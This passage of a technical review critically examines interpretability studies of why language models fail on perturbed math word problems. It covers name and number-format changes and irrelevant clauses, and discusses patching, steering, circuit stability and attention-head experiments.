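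The result for Qwen2.5-7B raises a similar doubt. The model solves about 90 per cent of GSM8K problems in both of the other studies, so at most about 10 per cent could have gone from wrong to right with the new number formats. Since 39.6 per cent went from right to wrong, its accuracy must have dropped by at least about 30 points. In Faghih and colleagues' study, complete rewording lowered its average accuracy by only 6 points. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which uses the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, also reports that changes of format and phrasing have little effect on stronger models.

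It is unclear why writing out "percent" would do more harm than rewriting the whole problem. The scoring method may be responsible. A model that reads "5 dollars" may write "5 dollars" after the marker, where a scoring program might accept only a bare number. A limit on answer length could have a similar effect. Labiosa and colleagues found that a 100-token limit in their own work had cut off some models' working, and that the scoring program had treated those answers as empty. One modification that had seemed to raise the score by 7.3 points lowered it by 3.5 points when the model had 512 tokens. There is no evidence that either problem affected Han and colleagues' results, but their flip rates differ too much from other measurements to accept without knowing the accuracy on each version.

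### How the two runs drift apart

To see where a flip begins, Han and colleagues applied the logit lens to both runs. At each layer $\ell$ it gives two probability distributions over the next token, $p_\ell$ for the original and $q_\ell$ for the variant. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\Delta_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\ell\,\|\,m_\ell) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_\ell\,\|\,m_\ell), \qquad m_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_\ell + q_\ell),$$

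where KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. $\Delta_\ell$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum when they have no tokens in common.

In Mistral, the average divergence was about 1.7 times as large for flipped pairs as for the rest at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large by the final layer. The most probable token also began to differ earlier in flipped pairs, at layer 9.1 on average compared with 11.6. The averages were 13.0 and 14.7 in Llama, and 17.2 and 19.5 in Qwen. Han and colleagues describe this as a cascade, in which a small early difference grows as later layers process it.

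Some of that growth follows from the definition of a flip. Han and colleagues focused on the position of the answer, and at the final layer the logit lens reads the model's actual output. Only pairs with different answers have to differ there. The early difference is more informative because the definition doesn't require it, but it is also much smaller.

They summarised the cascade in an index, the proportion of layers at which the divergence increases after the first layer $\ell_0$ where the top tokens differ:

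$$\mathrm{CAI} = \frac{1}{L-\ell_0}\sum_{\ell=\ell_0}^{L-1}\mathbf{1}[\Delta_{\ell+1} > \Delta_\ell].$$

A tiny increase in divergence adds as much to the index as a large one. In Mistral the index averaged 0.616 for flipped pairs and 0.545 for the others, so divergence would rise at about 12 of every 20 layers in flipped pairs and 11 of every 20 in the others.

Han and colleagues used the AUC, or area under the curve, to measure how well the index predicts flips. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The index reached 0.679 in Mistral, 0.593 in Llama and 0.560 in Qwen. For Qwen, the layer of first divergence did slightly better, at 0.605. Even in Mistral, the index would rank a flipped pair below an unflipped one about a third of the time.

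The choice of comparison group may partly explain this. The group contains every pair that wasn't a flip, including pairs where the model got the original wrong, even if it then solved the variant. If Mistral solves about 60 per cent of the originals and 45 per cent of pairs flip, then 40 of every 55 "stable" pairs began with a wrong answer. Comparing flips only with pairs that the model solved both times would show more clearly what distinguishes a flip.

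### What patching located

Han and colleagues then took the first 60 flipped pairs for each model. At the positions where the two versions differed, they replaced the variant's activity with activity from the original run, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They call Llama's failures localised, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled. All three models had more than 60 flips from name changes alone, so if the name pairs came first in the data, these samples contain no number-format pairs.

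The low scores are questionable. The two versions differ only in the changed words, so replacing the activity at those words before the first layer would recreate the original problem and should restore the right answer every time. A patch after the first layer or two should come close. A score of 0 out of 60 suggests that something interfered with the patching. The formula Han and colleagues give copies activity between equal positions in the two texts. But the unit comes before the number in "$5" and after it in "5 dollars", so activity from the dollar sign could end up on the 5. A new name that splits into more tokens would shift every later token.

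Labiosa and colleagues ran this kind of check by replacing the activity at all layers at once. This corrected 90 per cent of failures in Llama-3-8B, but only 67 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and at most 65 per cent in the later Mistral. They treat patching results as exploratory for any model that scores below 80 per cent on this check. Han and colleagues' patching failed on the same two model families where replacing all layers was also unreliable. This unreliability can't explain the whole gap between 67 per cent and zero, and Labiosa and colleagues used different perturbations, such as typing errors. But it casts doubt on "distributed" and "entangled" as descriptions of the failures.

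Switching off the feed-forward part of a single layer corrected 29 of Qwen's 60 errors when the researchers could choose the layer separately for each problem, whereas supplying the right activity never corrected any. But Qwen has 28 layers with two parts each, which gives every wrong answer 56 chances to change. Han and colleagues don't make the essential comparison with how often the same ablations would spoil a right answer. The distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" also rests on small differences that chance could easily produce. Removing attention corrected 27 failures in Mistral and removing feed-forward parts corrected 21, while the figures for Qwen were 24 and 29.

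On average, removing attention restored Llama's answer at almost six layers, and removing the feed-forward part restored it at five. That is a lot of layers for a localised failure. Llama's wrong answers may simply have been close calls that many kinds of disturbance could reverse.

Another experiment on Qwen2.5-7B did trace a failure to a precise location. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave the model physics problems containing an irrelevant quantity and measured how much changing that quantity lowered its confidence in the right answer. On 20 problems with large effects, switching off one attention head in layer 16 cancelled the drop, while random disturbances of the same size did almost nothing. But the head mattered much less when the quantity was rewritten in an equivalent form, such as "200 W" as "0.2 kW". In four of five such problems, switching off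 a set of four heads that included it undid less than 35 per cent of the drop. Whether a failure in Qwen looks localised evidently depends on the perturbation and on what the researchers measure.

Even Llama's 43 successes are weak evidence about the kind of failure. Patching restored the original input, as it did for the typing errors Zhu and colleagues studied, so a shortcut could have produced the right answer again. The fault in the early layers could be a badly encoded amount or the absence of a dollar sign that normally triggers a shortcut. Distinguishing between these would require a swap like the one with 20 stamps, this time leaving "5 dollars" in place and transferring only a different amount.

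### From location to repair

Patching needs the original version of the problem, so it isn't a practical way to fix a model. Han and colleagues also tried repairs that don't need the original. In one, they added a steering vector (the average difference between original and variant activity) to the model's activity on every variant. This corrected 27 of 222 failures in Llama, 14 of 195 in Qwen and 16 of 305 in Mistral. Retraining a few selected layers did no better. Directly editing feed-forward weights in Qwen scored −1.1 per cent, and most of the edited outputs were malformed.

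Han and colleagues conclude that their categories predict how hard a failure is to repair. Llama's advantage over Mistral is unlikely to be due to chance, but its advantage over Qwen could be ($p \approx 0.08$ on a simple comparison of the two proportions). Each category contains only one model, so any other difference between the models could also explain the order. The gap between methods within Llama is larger, with patching correcting 72 per cent of the sampled failures and steering only 12 per cent of the full set. Steering applies an average correction, which can remove only what the failures have in common, whereas patching supplies the right activity for each problem.

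Labiosa and colleagues show why locating a failure may be a poor guide to repairing it. They used six perturbations, including typing errors, scanning errors and words that sound alike, and measured three things for each layer. Sensitivity is how far the perturbation moves the layer's average activity $\bar{h}$,

$$1 - \cos\big(\bar{h}_{\text{clean}},\,\bar{h}_{\text{perturbed}}\big).$$

Causal role is how often restoring the clean activity at that layer corrects the answer. Repairability is how much accuracy on perturbed problems improves after training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in the layers around that layer.

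The three measures peaked at different layers. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the two models that passed the patching check, a layer's sensitivity was strongly negatively correlated with its causal role (rank correlations between −0.72 and −0.88). The exact values mean little, because neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. The adapter results are stronger evidence. Patching in Llama-3-8B implicated layers 1 to 8, but adapters in layers 0 to 4 lowered accuracy on perturbed problems by 2.5 points, and adapters in layers 5 to 9 lowered it by 6.4. Adapters in the deepest window did best, raising accuracy by 1.1 points, while adapters in every layer lowered it by 9.9.

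Labiosa and colleagues call their explanation cascade disruption. A patch supplies the exact activity that one problem needs, whereas an adapter changes how the model processes every problem, including those it already solves. A change in an early layer also affects every layer after it, and they found that early adapters disturbed later activity on clean problems the most. The layers that Han and colleagues retrained in Llama, 3 to 5, are in this early region. Their 11.3 per cent recovery rate counts only problems that had flipped, so retraining could have corrected 25 of those and still made the model fail on more than 25 others.

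Researchers who edit facts in language models have run into the same difficulty. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used patching to locate the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and found it at layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the phrasing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a fact's location predicted the best layers to edit very well in one model (a correlation of 0.98) but weakly in another (0.33). Three methods of locating facts agreed in both models, so poor measurement of location doesn't explain the difference. In experiments on correcting AI agents, *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) found no easily obtained measurement that predicted whether a localised edit would work. Researchers may still be able to repair a failure at the place where they locate it, but they have to try the repair to find out.

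### Added words and "core" circuits

Another approach is to look for the parts of a model that stay the same when the wording changes. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of a question in most experiments: a polite word such as "please", a random word such as "banana", or an insult. They used 300 questions from GSM8K and 300 from each of two sets of general-knowledge and science questions, and limited each answer to a single token.

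Random words lowered average accuracy in all seven models, although the drop was not significant in the smallest Llama. Gemma-2-2B fell from 24.4 to 15.7 per cent. Random words usually did more harm than mild insults, so hostility wasn't necessary for the effect. Strong insults reduced Gemma-2-2B's accuracy by 36 per cent when they came at the end of the question and by 10 per cent when they came at the beginning. When the models could answer freely, most of the effects disappeared, and only Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-7B still did significantly worse with random words. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from putting an odd word directly before a forced one-token answer.

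Shimgekar and colleagues mapped which internal features contributed to each answer in three small open models. They called the quarter of features whose activity varied least across the added words "core" and the quarter that varied most "variant". On the science questions, the added words raised the average activity of variant features by 108 to 163 per cent and lowered that of core features by 32 to 42 per cent. The researchers suggest that the added words divert computation from stable reasoning circuits.

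The result is partly circular, because they chose the variant features by whether their activity changed when the words changed. In the examples they list, the most active features responded to the added word, such as "please" or "banana". Such features are bound to count as variant, and their activity shows only that the model detected the word. The features' influence on the answer is a fairer test, since it wasn't used to select them. That influence changed by an average of 49 per cent for variant features, 45 per cent for random ones and 40 per cent for core ones, and on one of the three question sets it changed more for core features than for variant ones.

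A feature can also be core without reflecting sound reasoning. A shortcut that subtracts the number after "gives" would remain stable when someone adds "please" to the stamp problem. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B answered 1.3 per cent of the original questions correctly and Llama-3.2-1B 2.7 per cent, so their core features were rarely solving the problem.

### How much circuits depend on the method

Comparing circuits across wordings assumes that the same model and task would give roughly the same circuit twice. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on GPT-2 small and a much-studied task, completing sentences such as "Nadia and Omar went to the shop, and Omar gave a stamp to" with the right name. He ran 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, varying the scoring metric, ablation type, prompts and other choices. About half produced no circuit under his rules.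 Among the 7,561 that did, the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections.

The analyses also reached different conclusions. The most common, at 41 per cent, placed the behaviour in a widespread circuit in the early layers, and the next, at 28 per cent, placed it in a small circuit in the late layers. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement more than fixing any other choice, but pairs of analyses still disagreed 59 per cent of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale held size constant and asked only which part of the model was responsible, disagreement fell to 27 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. Circuits do contain information about the model, but a single analysis is weak evidence of where a behaviour is located.

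The way researchers compare circuits can also make them look more similar than they are. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) reports a high overlap between the most important attention heads of two models trained on simple logical proofs. Many heads had tied scores, and the software always broke the ties in the same way. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap dropped sharply. Any count of shared components needs a check like this, including the count of neurons shared by equations, word problems and code.

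The circuit that researchers find also depends on the examples they use, even when the method stays the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) attributes this instability to variation in a component's importance from one input to the next, averaging over a limited number of inputs, and the use of a cut-off to decide which components belong to the circuit. A component just above the cut-off in one sample may fall just below it in another. The circuit might still have a stable core, with only the components near the cut-off changing. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a method that gives more consistent circuits when the examples change, but also finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. This could be a sign of pattern-specific shortcuts, or the model could be applying the same rule after processing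 each template differently.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to keep only the stable part. They delete examples at random many times, find a circuit each time, and keep a component only if it appears in more than a fraction $\tau$ of the results. If each example has a probability $p$ of deletion, the component is guaranteed, with high confidence, to stay in the circuit after any

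$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or substitutions of examples. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, that allows five changes. On language tasks, the resulting circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections and were at least as accurate. The guarantee covers a few changed examples, however, and rewriting every "$5" as "5 dollars" would change far more than five.

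Wordings can still be compared if the method stays fixed. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) did this for addition in Gemma-2-2B, with numbers of one to eight digits. He ranked all the connections by importance for each of the 64 combinations of lengths, without deciding which ones belonged to a circuit, and compared the rankings. Sums with the longer number first formed a different group from sums with the longer number second. Accuracy also differed between a combination and its reverse, in some cases by more than 20 per cent, although swapping the numbers doesn't change the answer.

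Sun concludes that the model hasn't fully learned that order doesn't matter in addition. The matching differences in accuracy make this more convincing than a difference between circuits alone. But the number of groups depends on how similar two rankings must be to count as the same. Requiring a correlation of 0.6 gives about five groups, while requiring 0.4 gives one. The same design would suit names and number formats if it also measured how much the rankings for a single format vary between samples of problems. If the rankings for "$5" and "5 dollars" differ no more than two rankings for "$5" from separate samples, there is no evidence that the model handles the two formats differently.

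## An irrelevant sentence traced through the layers

When a model subtracts the five small kiwis, it may have misread the sentence about them, chosen the wrong operations or made an arithmetic error. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) separated setting up a problem from calculating its answer, both in models' scores and inside their layers. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes) then divided solving a problem into four stages and looked for the stage where an irrelevant sentence causes the error.

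### Setting up a problem and calculating the answer

In one GSM8K problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. Asking for the answer, $10, tests both setting up the expression and calculating its value. Cheng and colleagues also tested these skills separately. They tested calculation by asking for the value of 12 × (50/60), and set-up by asking for the expression without its value or by replacing the numbers with letters so that the right response was x × (y/60).

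They gave these tasks to seven Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Without written steps, the models were better at setting up GSM8K problems than at calculating the answers. When the problems used letters instead of numbers, Llama-3-8B wrote a correct expression for 45.7 per cent of them and Qwen2.5-32B for 76.8 per cent. Writing out the steps helped calculation much more than set-up.

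| Gain from written steps on GSM8K (percentage points) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem | 64.8 | 68.5 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Calculation only | 64.8 | 60.5 | 51.2 | 58.2 |
| Set-up with numbers | 15.8 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| Set-up with letters | 11.0 | 13.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

These gains also show how poorly the models calculated without written steps. Llama-3-8B gained 64.8 points, so it must have started at 35.2 per cent or lower. By the same reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B started at 41.8 per cent or lower, far below the 76.8 per cent it scored on the set-up.

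Calculation was the main obstacle only when a problem had several steps. On SVAMP, where each problem needs one operation, even the smallest Llama models did better at calculation than at set-up. This fits the trouble Lin and colleagues' models had passing intermediate results along internally.

The set-up was also unreliable. Even with written steps, Llama-3-8B gave a correct expression in letters for only 56.7 per cent of the problems, yet it must have solved at least 64.8 per cent of the versions with numbers. It could evidently reach some answers without being able to state the general formula. Working through numbers one step at a time may be easier than writing a single long expression. Cheng and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model saw some of the test questions in training.

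They suggest that arithmetic errors may explain why scores drop on altered problems. That explanation doesn't work for irrelevant sentences, because they don't change the arithmetic needed. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found the drops in NoOp scores in models that wrote out their steps.

To find out when models use each skill, Cheng and colleagues gave them simple problems such as "Emma has 5 apples. They get 3 more apples", which models can answer in one pass through their layers. At the last token in Llama-3-8B, the logit lens detected the operation at around layers 13 and 14. The two numbers appeared at layers 15 and 16, and the feed-forward parts began to compute the answer at about layer 18.

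They checked this order with a swap like the one with 20 stamps, copying activity from a problem that requires 5 + 3 into one that requires 11 − 7. If the copied activity contains only the operation, the model should add the second problem's own numbers and answer 18. The probability of 18 began to rise with patches at layer 13 and peaked at layer 14. It fell with patches from layer 15 onwards, and the first problem's answer, 8, became the dominant answer, as expected if the copied activity now also contained the first problem's numbers.

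The operation also transferred from problems that had no numbers. Transferring activity from a problem about x − y made the model favour 2 over 8 as the answer to 5 + 3, and whether the two problems told similar stories made little difference. The same order of events occurred in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, though at deeper layers.

These swaps are good evidence that models represent an operation separately from the names and numbers in a problem, and that later layers can apply it to other numbers. They are weaker evidence about how the model chose the operation, because a shortcut that turns "get more" into addition and "give away" into subtraction would produce a signal that transfers equally well. Most of the problems also needed only one operation. Llama-3-8B solved only 16.5 per cent of those that needed two, so the researchers examined two-step problems only in the Qwen models.

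### Four stages in Llama-3.3-70B

Qu and Gomes studied longer problems in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. In their main example, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns a day.

On this account, by layer 22 the model has dropped story details such as "Janet" and "ducks" and kept the relations: x eggs come in, y and z go out, and the rest sell for u each. By layer 36, it has chosen the operations, (x − y − z) × u. By layer 40, it has inserted the numbers to get (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, and in the remaining layers it calculates the answer, 18.

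They located the boundaries using 1,200 problems that the model had solved without written steps, drawn from 75 GSM-Symbolic templates. At each layer, they took the activity just before the answer and measured how similar it was between pairs of problems. At layers 22 and 36, the activity became less similar for problems from different templates but stayed as similar as before for problems from the same template. This suggests that the activity had come to reflect the structure of the problem. At layer 40, the activity also diverged for problems from the same template, as it should when it begins to reflect their different numbers. It diverged again for both kinds of pair at layer 80.

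The similarity curves show when the activity changes but not what it represents, so the researchers added linear probes and activation patching.

| Boundary | Stage that ends there | Evidence from probes | Evidence from patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22 | Dropping story details | Accuracy for story words falls from 78 to 53 per cent, close to chance; operations become easier to read | No separate test |
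| Layer 36 | Choosing operations | No clear change | The question's effect on the choice of operations has mostly ended |
| Layer 40 | Inserting numbers | Accuracy for the problem's numbers rises from chance to 77 per cent | The effect of the question's numbers drops sharply |
| Layer 80 | Calculating | Accuracy for the answer rises from chance at layer 40 to 93 per cent | No separate test |

The boundary at layer 36 depends on patching because a probe needs a correct label to learn from, and a plan can take many equivalent forms. For the patching, Qu and Gomes paired problems with longer versions that had one extra clause and needed one extra operation. They padded the shorter problem with a clause that required no calculation, so that both had the same length. They then overwrote the activity at every word of the longer problem with activity from the padded one, a single layer at a time,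 and let the model write out its solution. The effect of each patch was

$$\rho = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{long}}}{\ell_{\text{padded}} - \ell_{\text{long}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability of the longer problem's correct answer in each run. A value of 1 means that the model gave this answer no more support than it would have in the padded problem, and 0 means that the patch had no effect.

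The effect was close to 1 up to layer 22 and fell to 0.21 by layer 36. When the two problems differed only in their numbers, it fell later, from 0.62 at layer 39 to 0.26 at layer 40. This difference is the best evidence for separate stages, because it shows that the model takes in the required operations from the question at earlier layers than it takes in the numbers.

A second experiment on layer 36 is harder to interpret. The researchers put the same worked solution after both problems, which was complete for the padded problem but lacked a step for the longer one. When they copied activity from the solution's last token in the padded run into the longer problem's run, the model became more likely to stop and write its answer. The effect rose from 0.08 at layer 30 to 0.88 at layer 36. Qu and Gomes conclude that the copied activity contains the plan, but it may contain only a signal that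 the solution is finished.

The other boundaries also need caution. Layer 80 is the last layer, so the answer has to be readable there in problems that the model solved. At layer 22, the story details disappear only from the position just before the answer, and attention heads can still fetch them from other positions. At the position where the model was about to write its solution, the names became harder to read at layer 22 but easier again at layer 40.

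The full sequence also comes from the minority of problems that Llama-3.3-70B could solve without writing out its steps. It answered 24 per cent of the GSM-Symbolic problems correctly this way and 95 per cent with written steps. The change at layer 22 still appears when the model writes out its steps, but the model then inserts the numbers and calculates as it writes instead of doing everything in one pass.

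### Where the irrelevant sentence takes effect

Because the original NoOp questions were not available, Qu and Gomes made their own. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three irrelevant clauses for each template, and the researchers chose one that left the calculation unchanged but was plausible enough to distract. They wrote a matching neutral clause that used the same number in a context that did not suggest any calculation, and added filler words to make the lengths equal. In the duck problem, for instance, the distracting clause might be that five of the eggs are smaller than the rest, and the neutral clause that Janet lives at number five.

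The neutral clauses separate the effect of a distracting meaning from the effects of extra length and an extra number. With written steps, accuracy was 95.0 per cent on the original problems, 89.8 per cent with neutral clauses and 78.0 per cent with distracting ones. Neutral clauses without digits had almost no effect, so an irrelevant number lowers accuracy somewhat by itself. The meaning of the distracting clauses caused about two-thirds of the total drop.

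However, some of those clauses may have been ambiguous. The researchers wanted clauses that were not easy to ignore, and the replication of the NoOp test that filtered out doubtful sentences found almost no loss of accuracy on those that remained. If a model subtracts because it interprets an ambiguous clause differently, that would also appear inside the model as a different choice of operations.

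To locate the failure, the researchers took 346 pairs in which the model solved the neutral version but failed the distracting one. They replaced the activity at every word of the distracting problem with activity from the neutral one, again one layer at a time. Up to layer 22, this fully restored support for the right answer ($\rho = 1.00$). By layer 36, the effect had fallen to 0.10. It fell in the same way when they used neutral clauses without digits.

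This timing matches the stage at which the model chooses operations. If the distracting clause had mainly caused the model to insert the wrong number into a correct plan, the patch should have kept much of its effect until layer 39, as it did when only the numbers differed. A separate test on direct answers points to the same layers. Patching only the position before the answer had almost no effect at layer 22 but restored about half of the lost support at layer 36. The copied activity probably did not contain the answer, because a probe still could not read the answer at layer 40.

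The patching doesn't show, as the researchers also conclude, that the error does not arise earlier, when the model drops the story details. As with changed names, patching at an early layer effectively gives the model the other version of the problem, in this case the neutral one. Suppose that by layer 10 the model has misread the clause, representing the five small eggs as eggs Janet no longer has. Copying in the neutral question at layer 15 would erase that mistake and restore the right answer. The patching shows when the clause affects the rest of the computation, but the misreading may have happened well before that.

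### Switching attention heads off and turning them up

Qu and Gomes then looked for the attention heads that let the distracting clause influence the written solution. They used 720 failures in which the model's working included a number found only in that clause. In each, they located the sentence where the number first appeared and took its first token, $t^*$, as the target. They scored each head $h$ by how much it supported this token through its attention to the distracting clause:

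$$\mathrm{DLA}_h = \sum_{p \in C} \alpha_h[r,p]\; W_U[t^*]^{\top} W_O^h V_p^h.$$

Here $C$ is the set of tokens in the clause, $r$ is the position just before the target, and $\alpha_h[r,p]$ is the share of attention that the head gives to token $p$. The remaining factors measure how much the information the head copies from $p$ raises the logit of $t^*$.

Between layers 23 and 36, the sentence that used the distracting number had 163 heads supporting it and 134 opposing it. The researchers call this set of 297 heads compact, but it includes more than a quarter of the heads in those layers.

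They then switched the heads off on problems the model normally solved, and doubled the heads' output on problems where the irrelevant clause had led to a wrong answer. They also ran both experiments on two smaller models.

| Result (%) | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved problems still correct with opposing heads off | 47 | 27 | 0 |
| Same, with supporting heads off | 6 | 0 | 23 |
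| Same, with random heads off | 98 | 82 | 91 |
| Failed problems corrected by doubling opposing heads | 51 | 31 | 26 |
| Same, by doubling supporting heads | 33 | 37 | 24 |
| Same, by doubling random heads | 19 | 22 | 21 |

With all 297 heads switched off, Llama-3.3-70B solved only 2 per cent of the problems, compared with 98 per cent when the researchers switched off 297 random heads from outside layers 23 to 36. The comparison therefore shows that heads in these layers matter more than heads elsewhere, but it does not show that the chosen heads matter more than others in the same layers. Removing any quarter of the heads from 14 consecutive layers might do severe damage.

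The kinds of mistake the model made are better evidence of what these heads do. For each set of heads, two people independently classified 60 wrong solutions without knowing which heads were off. They agreed that wrong or missing operations caused 91 per cent of the failures when the chosen heads were off, compared with 10 per cent when random heads were off.

In one problem, a fog bank takes 398 minutes to cover every 3 miles of a city that is 42 miles across. The right answer is 5,572 minutes. With random heads turned off, the model planned the calculation correctly but made a small error and answered 5,570. With the chosen heads turned off, it worked out the time per mile and then stated that the fog would cover the whole city in 398 minutes. It could still write coherently and divide, so it had not lost its general ability to use language.

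Doubling the opposing heads corrected 51 per cent of the failures in Llama-3.3-70B. Doubling random heads corrected 19 per cent, which suggests that the model had been close to solving some of these problems, so the effect specific to the opposing heads is nearer 32 points. Like Han and colleagues' repair rates, the 51 per cent covers only problems that the model had failed. Those were 22 per cent of the distracting problems, so correcting half of them would raise accuracy on the full set by about 11 points. That gain would disappear if doubling also made the model fail one in seven of the problems it had solved.

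### Why the supporting heads also helped

Qu and Gomes' explanation is that the opposing heads act to keep the irrelevant clause out of the plan, but the supporting heads outweigh them. If so, doubling the supporting heads should have made the failures harder to correct. Instead, it corrected 33 per cent of them in Llama-3.3-70B, well above the figure for random heads.

The researchers point out that the score measures only one direct effect of a head on one token through its attention to one clause, whereas doubling a head strengthens everything it contributes throughout the solution. A head that slightly favours the distracting number may also carry the information that Janet eats three eggs and bakes with four. The ablation results support this, since the supporting heads mattered more for solving ordinary problems. When such a head is doubled, the stronger signals about the relevant quantities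 could outweigh the stronger signal about the irrelevant one.

Readers can therefore infer little about what a head mainly does from the terms "supporting" and "opposing", and the results don't show that the supporting heads cause the failures. A more direct test would leave the heads on and block only their attention to the irrelevant clause.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, tried an intervention of this kind with different heads and smaller models. They first put an unrelated sentence about computers before factual prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". They then looked for heads that attended to the unrelated sentence and supported the right answer less than they did without that sentence. The ten highest-scoring heads were almost the same across six tasks, two of which used word problems with irrelevant information.

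If a head gives a share $a$ of its attention to the irrelevant text, its output is $P + U$, where $P$ comes from that text and $U$ from everything else. Blocking the irrelevant text changes the output to

$$\frac{U}{1-a}.$$

This removes $P$ and strengthens the contribution from the rest of the prompt, by a third when $a$ is 0.25. In one test on word problems with written steps, an irrelevant sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64 to 47 per cent, and blocking the sentence in about ten heads raised it to 59. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 66 to 38 per cent, and blocking raised it to 51.

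Kukreja and colleagues found that support for the right answer fell mainly because $U$ was smaller, not because the irrelevant text counted directly against that answer. This would be consistent with a sound procedure receiving weaker input, but any added text competes for a head's attention. The loss was much smaller when the researchers compared irrelevant sentences with filler of the same length.

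The intervention also requires knowing which text is irrelevant, which is what the model gets wrong in a NoOp problem. Its success shows that the model can solve many of the problems when the irrelevant text is identified for it. The locations of the heads don't match the four-stage account very well either. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of the 20 highest-scoring heads are in the last third of the layers, whereas Qu and Gomes place the failure before the middle of Llama-3.3-70B. The late heads may pass on the effects of an earlier wrong choice, or unrelated sentences and plausible distractors may interfere in different ways.

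### Other models and tasks

The same sequence of changes appears in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but the relative depths differ. Story details fade about a quarter of the way through Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B, but almost halfway through Qwen2.5-14B. In both smaller models, replacing the distracting question with the neutral one also stopped working during the stage when the model chooses operations.

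The head experiments carried over less well. Switching off the chosen heads did severe damage in all three models, but the opposing heads mattered most in Qwen and the supporting heads in the other two. Doubling the chosen heads helped much less in the smaller models. In Qwen, it corrected 26 per cent of failures at best, compared with 21 per cent for random heads, each with a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so there is no clear evidence that doubling the chosen heads works better than doubling random ones in that model. In Gemma, doubling the supporting heads worked best, the opposite of what the explanation for Llama would predict.

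Qu and Gomes also probed Llama-3.3-70B on two other sets of questions. On SVAMP, story words, operations, numbers and answers became harder or easier to read at the same layers as before. The other set, PhantomWiki, contains questions about family relationships in fictional biographies, such as who someone's mother's husband is. Relation words were readable by layer 22, as operations were in the arithmetic problems. The names needed for the intermediate steps became slightly easier to identify at layer 39, and the probe for the final answer became fully accurate only at layer 80. The researchers call the PhantomWiki result a proof of concept, and they did not repeat the patching or head experiments on either set.

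Finding similar boundaries in such a different task could mean that the model has a general procedure for reasoning, or that the boundaries have little to do with reasoning. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes four stages for language models in general, based on what happens when researchers delete or swap layers. The middle layers first build up features of the text and later turn them into predictions. This division would separate early information about content from late information about the answer in almost any task, but it would not by itself explain why operations and numbers separate at layers 36 and 40.

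### A learned cue or a misread sentence

A model that sets aside names, represents the operations and then applies them to the numbers is not simply looking up a similar story and replaying its solution. The swaps by Cheng and colleagues are the strongest evidence against that idea. But a shortcut need not depend on names or wording. After reducing Janet's ducks to x, y and z, the model could just as easily apply "use every number in the problem" or "subtract any part of the total that the problem mentions". Either shortcut could make the planning stage choose wrongly, and the patching results would look the same.

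There is good reason to think models could learn such habits. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, notes that superficial shortcuts often succeed on standard problems, which need only a straightforward calculation with the given numbers. GSM8K problems contain no distractors, so a model that learns from similar examples would rarely get an answer wrong by using every number.

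If the habit comes from the examples, different examples should weaken it. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems with a controlled number of irrelevant quantities. Training on problems with many irrelevant quantities made models more resistant to distraction, even on types of problem outside the training set. A learned cue would explain this, but training could also have taught the models to represent irrelevant quantities more accurately.

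In the same experiments, Yang and colleagues found that irrelevant information harmed both the choice of steps and the arithmetic, which casts doubt on the idea that distraction affects only one stage. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1 got every step right 26 per cent of the time with one irrelevant item and 2 per cent with fifteen. Yang and colleagues' problems had far more distractors than those of Qu and Gomes, so one extra clause may disturb only the choice of operations, while many may disturb both that choice and the arithmetic.

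Single keywords are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes that identify the kind of step a model is writing, such as deduction or algebra, still worked better than chance on passages with vocabulary typical of a different kind of step. The model's internal activity therefore contains information beyond the most obvious words, though the model may not rely on it. A habit of using every number in a problem also wouldn't depend on keywords.

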